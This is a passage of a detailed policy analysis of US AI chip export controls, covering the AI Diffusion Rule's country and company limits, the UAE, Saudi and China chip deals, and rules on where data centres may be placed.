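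### The limits for approved companies

National validated end users had their own limits, which BIS set out quarter by quarter:

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 26,400 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 35,200 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 52,800 |
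| Apr–Jun 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 74,700 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 96,700 |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 118,700 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

BIS appears to have chosen round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. Every limit is an exact multiple of 15,825, which matches the H100's TPP to within rounding error.

These were limits on what a company held during the period, so a company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could add 20,000 in April. Chips that failed or were moved away would stop counting, and the regulation has no exclusion for chips the company bought before 2025. Approved companies also had to send BIS an inventory of each facility twice a year, including losses. These inventories are much closer to a real count of the installed base. BIS could ask for them because it was dealing with a few companies that wanted something in return.

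The limits have a lag of about 12 months or one generation. BIS based them on "an extensive analysis" of cluster sizes and growth, but it did not publish the sizes or growth rates it had assumed. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data", market realities or industry expertise. Its members wanted to sell more chips, so it would have objected to almost any limit, but it had a point about the data because nobody outside the government could check BIS's analysis.

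The schedule does allow a rough check. If each limit is a year behind the frontier, the limit of 100,000 H100s for the end of 2025 implies that BIS put the largest training clusters at about that size at the end of 2024. That fits well with the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI had started up in Memphis a few months before.

For 2026, the same method gives a frontier cluster of 320,000 H100-equivalents, which looks too low. IFP reported early that year that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s, which it estimated would provide about as much computing power as an AI lab the size of OpenAI has. Since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100, such a lab has about two million H100-equivalents. The lab spreads these chips across several sites and models, and uses many of them to run models for customers, but BIS's figure would be right only if the lab used no more than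 16% of them for its largest training run.

Planned electricity use gives another estimate of the frontier. Several American developers had planned sites for 2026 that would each draw about a gigawatt. A B200 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt could run about 500,000 of them, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If one developer had used a site like that for a single model by the end of 2026, the company limit of 270,000 H100-equivalents would have been about a quarter of the frontier. At the growth rate implied by BIS's schedule, a company at the limit would have been nearly a year and a half behind.

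Both estimates are crude, but they suggest the limits would have been somewhat stricter than BIS intended, at least by late 2026. The lag would have grown during 2027 in any case, because BIS set one limit for the whole year. Even if 320,000 H100s had been exactly a year behind in January, they would have been almost two years behind by December.

A company with 320,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete about 10²⁷ operations in three months, ten times the amount of training at which BIS began to control a model's weights. Approved companies also had to agree not to train such models outside Tier 1 without permission, so the size of their clusters made little difference as long as they kept the agreement. The cap was there in case a company broke the agreement, or a government seized its buildings and ignored it. BIS was relying on the most advanced models having improved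 enough by then that one trained with 10²⁷ operations would no longer be among the most dangerous.

### How quickly a fixed limit falls behind

The country allocation had no schedule. BIS promised only to hold annual reviews of the figure for years after 2027, with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It also explained the number less fully. It said the licensing policy would let users develop any model short of the frontier, but it did not tie the allocation to a cluster size, though it had done so for the approved companies.

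Suppose a cap stays at C chips while the largest clusters start at F and grow by a factor of g each year. After t years, the cap as a share of the frontier is

share = C ÷ (F × gᵗ)

BIS's company limits rise from 120,000 H100s in early 2026 to 320,000 in early 2027, which suggests it expected growth of about 2.7 times a year. Moving these limits back a year, as before, puts the frontier cluster at 120,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. On those figures, the country allocation of 50,000 was 42% of a frontier cluster when BIS issued the rule and 16% a year later. If growth continued at the same rate, the share would fall to 6% in early 2027 and about 2% in early 2028, just after the allocation expired.

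At this rate, the share halves every eight and a half months. It would halve every twelve months if clusters only doubled each year, and every six months if they quadrupled. The actual rate is uncertain, and the evidence for 2026 suggests that 2.7 is somewhat low.

The lag in time is easier to work out, because a fixed cap falls another year behind every year, whatever the growth rate. A country that filled its allocation on the first day would have been about 11 months behind the frontier. By the beginning of 2028, it would have been almost four years behind, far more than the one generation BIS thought right for approved companies.

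Some people would call a cap that tightens by itself a success if the aim is to keep most countries well away from the frontier, since officials don't have to announce unpopular cuts. But the same allocation also has to cover the banks, universities and hospitals that BIS said it wanted to supply, and their needs grow as AI becomes more useful. By 2027, a limit meant to prevent a national frontier project could have mainly restricted ordinary AI services.

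There is also an argument for lowering the number of chips a cap allows, because training keeps getting more efficient and 50,000 H100s can produce a more capable model each year. If the danger is that a model reaches some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, a constant cap becomes looser over time. It becomes tighter only if the danger depends on how close a country is to the leaders. BIS wrote mostly about the frontier, which implies that its country allocation should have risen as the company limits did. Someone more worried about absolute capability would have wanted both to fall.

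### When ordinary computers outgrew the limit

The United States used similar controls on supercomputers during the 1990s. It measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences above certain thresholds. It also sorted countries into tiers, as it did again in 2025. In 1996, a seller needed a licence to send a civilian buyer in China or Russia any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. By 2002, after several increases, the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, a 27-fold rise in six years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

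Officials kept raising the threshold for licensing computers because ordinary machines kept reaching it. A threshold that covered only weapons laboratories' computers one year would cover office servers a few years later. Requiring licences for these servers did little for security, since buyers could get similar machines elsewhere.

The unit eventually failed as well. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce concluded that the measure could no longer keep up with changes in computer design. It gave clusters of cheap, widely available microprocessors similar scores to specially built vector computers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, even though the vector computers mattered much more for national security.

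The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need, and gives a vector processor three times the weight of an ordinary one. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion such operations per second after weighting. The new formula sorted computers better, but computers kept improving, so the threshold kept rising. It began at 0.75 in 2006. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, a US rule carrying out decisions by a group of governments that coordinate export controls, raised it again. In 2023, a commenter on the chip controls noted that it stood at 29 and would soon be 70. A single H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so two in one server are enough to cross even the higher threshold.

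The supercomputer thresholds applied to each machine, so a buyer could have any number of computers just below the line. When officials were slow to raise the thresholds, exporters had to file large numbers of licence applications for ordinary goods. A country cap limits the total, so a buyer eventually can't get any more chips if officials are slow to raise it.

The AI Diffusion Rule set both a performance threshold for counting a chip and a limit on each country's allocation, and both would have become stricter over time if left unchanged. BIS set the threshold at 4,800 in 2022, when it was targeting the best chips on the market, and kept it there in the 2025 rule. As cheaper chips pass that mark, more of what a country buys counts against an allocation that is itself falling behind the frontier. The association's complaint that BIS was imposing quotas on "mainstream computing products"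 was premature in 2025, when a chip that counted typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it would probably have become correct if BIS had left both numbers alone for ten years. A threshold that isn't updated matters even without caps, because the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, restored or added licence requirements for advanced chips in dozens of countries.

The supercomputer record suggests that officials raise limits when the pressure is strong enough, but they may not do so fast enough for AI. A threshold that grows by a factor of 1.7 a year would soon be far behind clusters that grow by a factor of 2.7, and after 2006 the supercomputer threshold grew by an average factor of only about 1.3 a year. Even if every annual review ended in agreement, a fixed cap would shrink by almost two-thirds relative to those clusters between reviews.

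A schedule of increases, such as the one for approved companies, deals with this as long as the forecast behind it is good, and BIS's forecast was decent for about two years. The alternative is to tie the cap to a quantity that changes on its own. The January 2026 limit on sales to China does this by capping a seller's shipments there at half of what it ships to American customers. A country cap could be a fixed percentage of the computing power installed in the United States, but someone would have to count American chips, which no licence requirement covers. It could also be tied to the size of the largest known training cluster, but the companies that own the largest clusters would then supply the figure that limits their foreign competitors.

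If officials have to guess at a cap, guessing low is safer because they can raise the cap quickly but cannot recall delivered chips. That favours a modest starting figure with scheduled increases that take effect unless someone stops them. BIS set a modest country allocation but did not schedule any increases.

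## Dividing the allowance among countries and companies

BIS first decided which countries would have a limit. It let companies in the 18 Tier 1 partners buy almost freely and kept the presumption of denial for Tier 3. Every country in between got the same allocation of 50,000 chips, whatever its size, and applicants could then request a share of it.

### The eighteen partners and the rest of Europe

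BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 18 as America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, countries with key roles in producing AI technology, and close NATO allies. The White House (2025) said they had "robust technology protection regimes" and technology industries aligned with American security and foreign policy.

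These reasons explain why Taiwan and the Netherlands qualified, since Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. They don't explain why Spain qualified and Poland didn't. The list left out 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. BIS published no country-by-country assessment, so a government that wanted to move up couldn't tell what it had to fix.

The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about restrictions on selected member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so", because they are frontline NATO allies. According to Morrison Foerster, partners and allies were still protesting in May 2025, when the Trump administration decided not to enforce the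 rule.

Splitting the EU also made the cap hard to enforce. There are no customs checks between Germany and Poland, and EU law lets companies move most sensitive goods between member states without an export licence. A German company could have bought any number of chips and driven them to Warsaw. This would have broken American law, but German officials would have had no reason to stop the shipment. If BIS was worried about chips leaking out through the EU's weaker members, it had a case for capping the whole EU but not Poland alone.

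Ownership mattered as well as location. Brookings points out that a company in a Tier 1 country could not buy freely if its parent was based outside Tier 1. A Polish bank would therefore have needed a licence to buy more chips in a year than the small-order exception allowed, even for its own data centre in Frankfurt.

### The same number for India and Iceland

An equal allocation looks very different from one country to the next. Here is what 50,000 H100s would have meant for four of them, using rounded figures for 2024:

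| Country | Population (millions) | Economy ($ billion) | People per chip | Chips per $ billion of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,450 | 3,900 | 29,000 | 13 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 940 | 180 | 53 |
| Singapore | 6 | 550 | 120 | 91 |
| Iceland | 0.39 | 33 | 8 | 1,500 |

Countries compare differently on existing data centre capacity. India and Singapore each had somewhat more than a gigawatt at about that time, Switzerland a few hundred megawatts and Iceland a little over a hundred. With cooling, 50,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, which is around 5% of India's or Singapore's capacity at the time and about half of Iceland's. India and Singapore are roughly equal on this measure, although India has 240 times as many people.

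If the purpose of a cap is to stop anyone assembling a frontier cluster, there is a good argument for giving every country the same number of chips, because such a cluster takes as many chips in a small country as in a large one. Suppose BIS had instead pooled the allocations of about 150 countries, 7.5 million H100s in all, and shared them out by population. Iceland would have received about 600. India, with nearly 30% of the people in Tier 2, would have received over two million. That is roughly the computing power IFP attributes to an AI lab the size of OpenAI, so the allocation would hardly have limited India.

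But equal allocations were too generous to small countries. Supporters of the cap wanted few spare chips in countries that BIS couldn't watch closely, and a country of 390,000 people with 50,000 chips would have had plenty to spare. Small neighbours could also combine their allocations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have about six million people between them and would have had 150,000 chips, three times as many as India.

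BIS could have scaled each country's allocation to the size of its economy and still kept a ceiling. For example, each country might get 10,000 chips plus 25 for every billion dollars of GDP, up to 100,000. India would reach the ceiling, while Switzerland would get about 33,500, Singapore about 24,000 and Iceland about 11,000. Singapore would object, with some justification, that it serves customers across Southeast Asia. Counting existing data centres in the formula would help Singapore, but it would also favour countries that built early over those trying to catch up.

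### What a government agreement was worth

The White House said a country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. The regulation allowed BIS to raise the allocation by "up to 100%", so a country that signed might have received a smaller increase. The rule included a space for the names of countries that had given assurances, but BIS listed none when it published the rule.

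The agreement could have been worth far more than an extra 50,000 chips. The security guidelines at the end of the rule required it before companies from outside Tier 1 could be approved as national validated end users, which had their own, much larger limits. If either government later withdrew, BIS could revoke those companies' approval and stop universal validated end users from operating in the country.

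Suppose India uses every channel to its limit by the end of 2027. Twenty companies use the small-order exception in full for three years. Three American cloud companies with universal approval each own a million H100-equivalents and place 7% of them in India, the most the rule allows in one Tier 2 country. Two Indian companies win national approval and reach their 2027 limit of 320,000.

| Channel | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
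|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Small orders | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Universal validated end users | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| National validated end users | 0 | 640,000 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 362,000 | 1,052,000 |

The agreement therefore brings India 690,000 chips, only 50,000 of them from the advertised doubling. But the text isn't entirely consistent, because another passage says only that the United States "may" seek government assurances before approving a national company. If officials had followed that passage and approved the two Indian companies without those assurances, the agreement would have added only 50,000 chips.

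These channels would also have undone much of the equality between countries. Brookings expected companies with universal approval to concentrate on the largest markets, such as India and Brazil. These companies could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1, so three countries at 7% each would use up most of that share. Many small countries might have received none of these chips and relied on their allocation.

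The rule gave governments no control over who received their country's allocation. BIS would have approved applications until the allocation ran out, so India could not have reserved 5,000 chips for its universities. The rule was also unclear about whether the allocation applied to American companies that had not won universal approval. One paragraph contained a presumption of approval for any buyer with a Tier 1 parent, with no stated limit, but the next applied the country allocation to all shipments into a Tier 2 country. The White House fact sheet suggests that the allocation would have applied to these companies.

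### The Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was considering letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. If those were Nvidia's B200s, each year's imports would equal about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The rule would have allocated the UAE 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years.

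The comparison exaggerates the change, because American companies would own most of the chips. PC Gamer reports that a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and much of the rest to American operators in the region, which could have used universal approval under the AI Diffusion Rule. A fairer comparison counts only G42's purchases, which Fortune put at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. That is three to nearly five times the 2027 limit for a national validated end user.

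The agreement was preliminary, and each shipment still needed a licence. The first licence for Nvidia's sales under it came in October 2025, and The National (2025) reports that it included no chips for G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* values that approval at tens of billions of dollars, while PC Gamer says only billions. Neither gives the number of chips.

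Microsoft received its own licences in September. Fortune (2025) reports that they covered more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, including the new GB300, under "stringent" safeguards, but Microsoft's announcement gave the amount as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s. The A100 is an older chip with less than a third of the H100's TPP, so the licences covered the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s, or about 5,000 GB300s.

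In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Nvidia and Humain had announced in May that they planned to install several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000, so Humain's approval covered the first stage and part of the rest.

By BIS's measure, TPP, each company's approval for 35,000 GB300s exceeded what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a national validated end user hold that quarter. Nvidia gave the GB300 a very high 4-bit speed, about 15,000 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of around 60,000. Each approval therefore came to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the rule's limit of 100,000. But at 8 bits the GB300 is only about as fast as a B200, and on that basis each approval would have fit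 within the limit.

*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce said BIS was "engaging" with the companies about those requirements, which suggests that the department settled the quantity of chips before it had settled all the details of the requirements.

It is much harder to tell how many chips had arrived by late 2026. American law generally keeps licence records confidential, and BIS has no public dashboard for these deals like the one it set up for country allocations. Construction plans give a rough idea of the scale. G42 was building Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and its first 200 megawatts were expected in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. At two kilowatts a chip, that is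 enough power for 100,000 chips, a fifth of one year's announced volume. Other Emirati data centres, including Microsoft's, would add to this.

The UAE had to offer investment as well as security. Tom's Hardware describes the chips as part of an agreement under which the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would be about a quarter of the country's economic output every year, so the figure is best treated as an ambition. Middle East AI News reports that deliveries still could not begin until the two governments had settled the UAE's investment commitments, a delay that frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

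For a while it looked as though BIS might make this kind of bargain a general rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog on federal rulemaking, BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review in February 2026. News reports early that year described a draft that would have tied the largest orders to government agreements or investment in the United States. BIS did not adopt that plan. The rule it issued in November 2026 requires licences for particular countries and uses, and Morrison Foerster's account of its main changes mentions no investment test.

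### H200s for China

The administration also negotiated over China, which the AI Diffusion Rule had left under a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

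Under the BIS rule that followed in January 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. The B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

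Only exports from the United States qualify. A chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Routing chips through the United States lets an American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country. The government may use an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

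Sellers must also show that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. Both totals are counted from the product's first US commercial shipments to the date of the licence application.

Suppose a seller has shipped a million H200s to American customers. It may sell up to 500,000 to China. That is already ten times the allocation BIS had planned for Poland. The limit then moves as American customers buy more, while a fixed stock cap stays where it is:

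| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s shipped to US customers so far | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Most that China may have received under the 50% limit | 500,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Most that China may hold under a fixed cap | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

In this example, American customers move on to newer chips after the second year, so the relative limit stops rising. A seller that wants to sell more chips to China then has a reason to keep selling the old chip at home, perhaps at a discount. The January rule also counts everything the seller has ever exported, so chips that fail don't make room for new ones as they would under a stock cap.

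The 50% limit keeps China from receiving more than a third of the H200s that go to China and the United States. It doesn't cap China's total computing power, because each qualifying product has its own limit. A seller with a second chip under the thresholds could also sell China half as many of those as it sells in the United States. But American customers can buy newer chips that China can't, so China's share of all the advanced chips going to the two countries would be well below a third.

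In practice, China's supply of H200s came to depend on both US licenses and Chinese import licenses. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August and put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten companies used their full allowance, they would have a million H200s, and the 50% limit would require American customers to have received two million.

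They never came close to the limit. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those idle chips may already count towards the limit. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which at $25,000 each would be fewer than 100,000. Most of the Hong Kong stock must therefore have been sold in other quarters or still be unsold.

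On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It did not explain why. The January rule remains in force, so sellers can still apply for licences.

### Published limits and private bargains

A published formula should be easier to plan around than a negotiated allowance. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in Warsaw could have looked up Poland's allocation, seen how much remained and decided whether to order. G42 had to wait six months after the preliminary agreement for its first approval, without knowing when it would come or how many chips it would cover. But a government can withdraw a formula, and BIS abandoned this one after four months. Officials also had discretion over national approval, so a Polish company that wanted more than its share of 50,000 chips would have had to negotiate too.

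Since November 2026, the rules have been simpler for most buyers but harder for some. Of the four countries in the first table, India, Switzerland and Iceland can generally import advanced chips without a licence, while buyers in Singapore usually need one unless they are American-owned. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still need licences, so they have to keep bargaining.

Bargaining gets more than a formula does from countries that have a lot to offer. The AI Diffusion Rule offered every Tier 2 government similar terms, so a rich country could not simply pay for a million chips. Negotiators could ask the UAE for whatever it was able to give, and ask again before each new shipment. That gave them leverage, but some of what they obtained was investment, which does not keep chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. Kenya might run its data centres just as securely but could not pledge a trillion dollars.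 A formula that rewards export enforcement gives such a country a way to earn more chips.

Private bargains also leave more room for favouritism. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals. He may just have been impatient with a slow agency, since the policy was to allow some of these sales. Outsiders can't easily tell whether favouritism was involved, because they don't see the applications or the reasons for approving them.

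Allocation by formula can also be opaque. Brookings complained that it was unclear which companies and countries BIS would favour for national approval, and BIS chose the 18 partners without publishing its assessments. But the list was public, so the Commission could object to it the same day. A government that prefers to negotiate could allow similar scrutiny by publishing each deal's quantity, conditions and deliveries, withholding only details that would help someone steal the chips.

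## Steering where data centres are built

The AI Diffusion Rule limited how many chips a country could receive and where the largest cloud companies could put theirs. A universal validated end user, a Tier 1 company with a single approval to build in most of the world, had to keep most of its computing power in Tier 1. According to Gibson Dunn, US export rules had never contained such a requirement. Ordinary export controls stop a company from sending goods somewhere, but under this rule the number of chips a company could send to Malaysia depended on how many it owned in Tier 1 locations such as Texas. The White House said it was essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology".

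### A company with a million chips

Under the regulation, as reproduced by AGORA, an approved company could install no more than 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS would have measured computing power as the total TPP of the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

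Take an American company with one million H100-equivalents that wants as many of them abroad, and as many in Tier 2, as the rule allows. It might spread them like this:

| Place | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
| The 18 partners | 250,000 | 25% |
| Malaysia | 70,000 | 7% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 40,000 | 4% |

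A US company with one million chips would have to use at least four Tier 2 countries to place the full 25% it is allowed there. A German company with as many chips could keep 750,000 in Germany and spread the rest across Tier 2 countries, without placing any in the United States.

The 7% limit applied to each country separately, but data centres in different countries can be close together. Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam all lie within about 60 kilometres of one another. The company could have put 70,000 H100-equivalents in each, for a total of 210,000 in that area.

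It would have had to tell BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

A company could have gone over a limit without sending any more chips abroad. If this one had scrapped 200,000 old chips in Ohio, its 70,000 in Malaysia would have risen from 7% of its total to almost 9%. The regulation says a company may not "transfer or install" more than 7%, so the company might not have broken the rule. But it couldn't have added a chip in Malaysia until it had replaced the ones it scrapped in Ohio.

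### What one more chip requires

Once the company has 70,000 chips in Malaysia, it must install about 13.3 chips elsewhere for each one it adds there, because its total must grow by 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14.3 chips. If the company is also at its other two limits, at least 7.1 of the 13.3 must be in the United States and no more than 2.6 can be in other Tier 2 countries. The 25% limit is much looser, since each further chip in Tier 2 requires only three more in Tier 1.

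To install 10,000 more chips in Malaysia, the company would therefore need to install about 133,000 more elsewhere. If all the chips were B200s, at two kilowatts each, they would need 20 megawatts in Malaysia and 266 megawatts in other countries.

This costs nothing extra if the company was going to buy the 133,000 chips anyway, as the largest cloud companies generally were. A smaller rival with 100,000 H100-equivalents in total could put only 7,000 in Malaysia, which is about 3,100 B200s and six megawatts. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 50,000 B200s, or 114,000 H100-equivalents, so a company would need 1.6 million in total to fill one there. Although the percentage is the same for every company, only a handful own enough chips at home to build a large site abroad.

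Oracle objected publicly. CSIS reports that one of its executives published a series of critical blog posts, and that the company planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit. If Oracle had spent half of that money on chips, at $25,000 per H100, it would have bought 130,000 and needed a worldwide total of almost 1.9 million to stay within the limit.

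A share limit rises as the company grows, whereas BIS's country allocation would have stayed the same for three years. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a company's total grew at that rate, its limit in one country would soon be far above the allocation:

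| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 6,250,000 |
| Most it may have in one Tier 2 country | 70,000 | 175,000 | 437,500 |
| Country allocation for everyone else | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock has grown even faster, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the limit would reach about 760,000 after two years.

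The effect could be large for Google. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. If Google had kept all of them, its limit in each Tier 2 country would have risen by 140,000, nearly three times a country's whole allocation.

A percentage therefore avoids one of the main faults of the country allocation, which would have fallen further behind the frontier every year. But it gives weaker protection against a government that seizes a data centre, because what the government gains depends on the number of chips there, not on their share of the company's total. The rule also set no limit on the combined number of chips that approved companies could install in a country. Ten companies with two million H100-equivalents each could together have put 1.4 million in Malaysia.

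The requirement to keep half at home could also prevent American companies from expanding abroad when electricity is short in the United States. For example, if a company is exactly at 50% and can't get a grid connection for its next site in Virginia, it can't expand in Norway either, even though Norway has spare hydroelectric power and is a Tier 1 partner.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

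Few companies were near that limit. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that over half of AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and over three-quarters in Tier 1. These are almost the same proportions BIS required. For the industry as a whole, the limits would mainly have stopped companies from shifting capacity away from the United States and Tier 1.

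Estimates by country have improved a good deal since then, but they still count different things. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been important in scientific supercomputing, had very little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these figures, estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. It argues that the distribution is still broadly representative, which is plausible for countries where companies announce their clusters but less so for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

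Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, used customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, leaving about 18% for everywhere else. The Chinese figure is a third lower than the estimate from 17 months earlier, but the methods are too different to show that China's share fell.

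Customs records cover chips that nobody announced, but they are accurate only if traders declare shipments honestly. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree because countries classify goods and treat transit differently, but it is hard to explain a sixfold gap that way. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count many servers in China as being in Malaysia.

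Counting buildings gives yet another result. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* reports a count by the insurer Allianz Trade of 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's total. Many of these buildings store files or run websites, and a small one counts as much as a campus with 100,000 AI chips.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
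| AI computing power since 2022, from trade and production records | 72% | about 10% |
| Number of operational data centres of all kinds | 45% | not given |

The best data on ownership also come from Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It assigns estimated chip sales to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so its totals can differ from those measured in BIS's TPP.

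These figures count chips by owner rather than by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so Epoch AI assigns those chips to the cloud companies. Outside investors own part of some large data centres. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support, accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI believes companies own most of these projects.

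The ownership data don't show which country the chips are in, so outsiders can't work out what share each company has abroad. The two sets of estimates do give a rough upper bound for the five together. Even if they owned all of the estimated 18% of the world's AI computing power that is outside the United States and China, that would be only a quarter of the 71% they own. As a group, they were therefore well within the 50% limit, and almost certainly within the 25% limit too, because much of the 18% is in Europe, Japan and other Tier 1 places. Only the 7% limit was likely to affect many of their plans, and only in the few countries where a company wanted to concentrate its computing power. The inventories BIS planned to collect from approved companies would have shown how much each one owned in each country.

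### What else decides the site

A company choosing a site weighs many factors besides export rules, usually starting with electricity. It will often pay more for power that is available now, because waiting can cost more than cheaper power saves. A B200 with its share of cooling uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so power that is four cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves about $700 per chip a year. If the chip and its equipment cost $40,000 and last five years, leaving them idle for six months while waiting for a grid connection wastes $4,000.

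Places with spare capacity on the grid have an advantage. CSIS describes a proposed 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil, next to an idle three-gigawatt substation and near undeveloped wind and hydroelectric power. Australia has plenty of energy and land, as well as experienced builders that lease finished data halls to cloud companies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about two gigawatts of AI data centres in Europe by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with France in the lead. The 2031 figure assumes that developers build most of what they have announced.

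Permit decisions can outweigh a location's other advantages. Singapore had excellent network connections and an early start, but it stopped approving new data centres in 2019 after projections showed they could use 12% of its electricity by 2030. It has since allowed modest expansion, including 80 megawatts for four new data centres and a further 300 megawatts promised in 2024.

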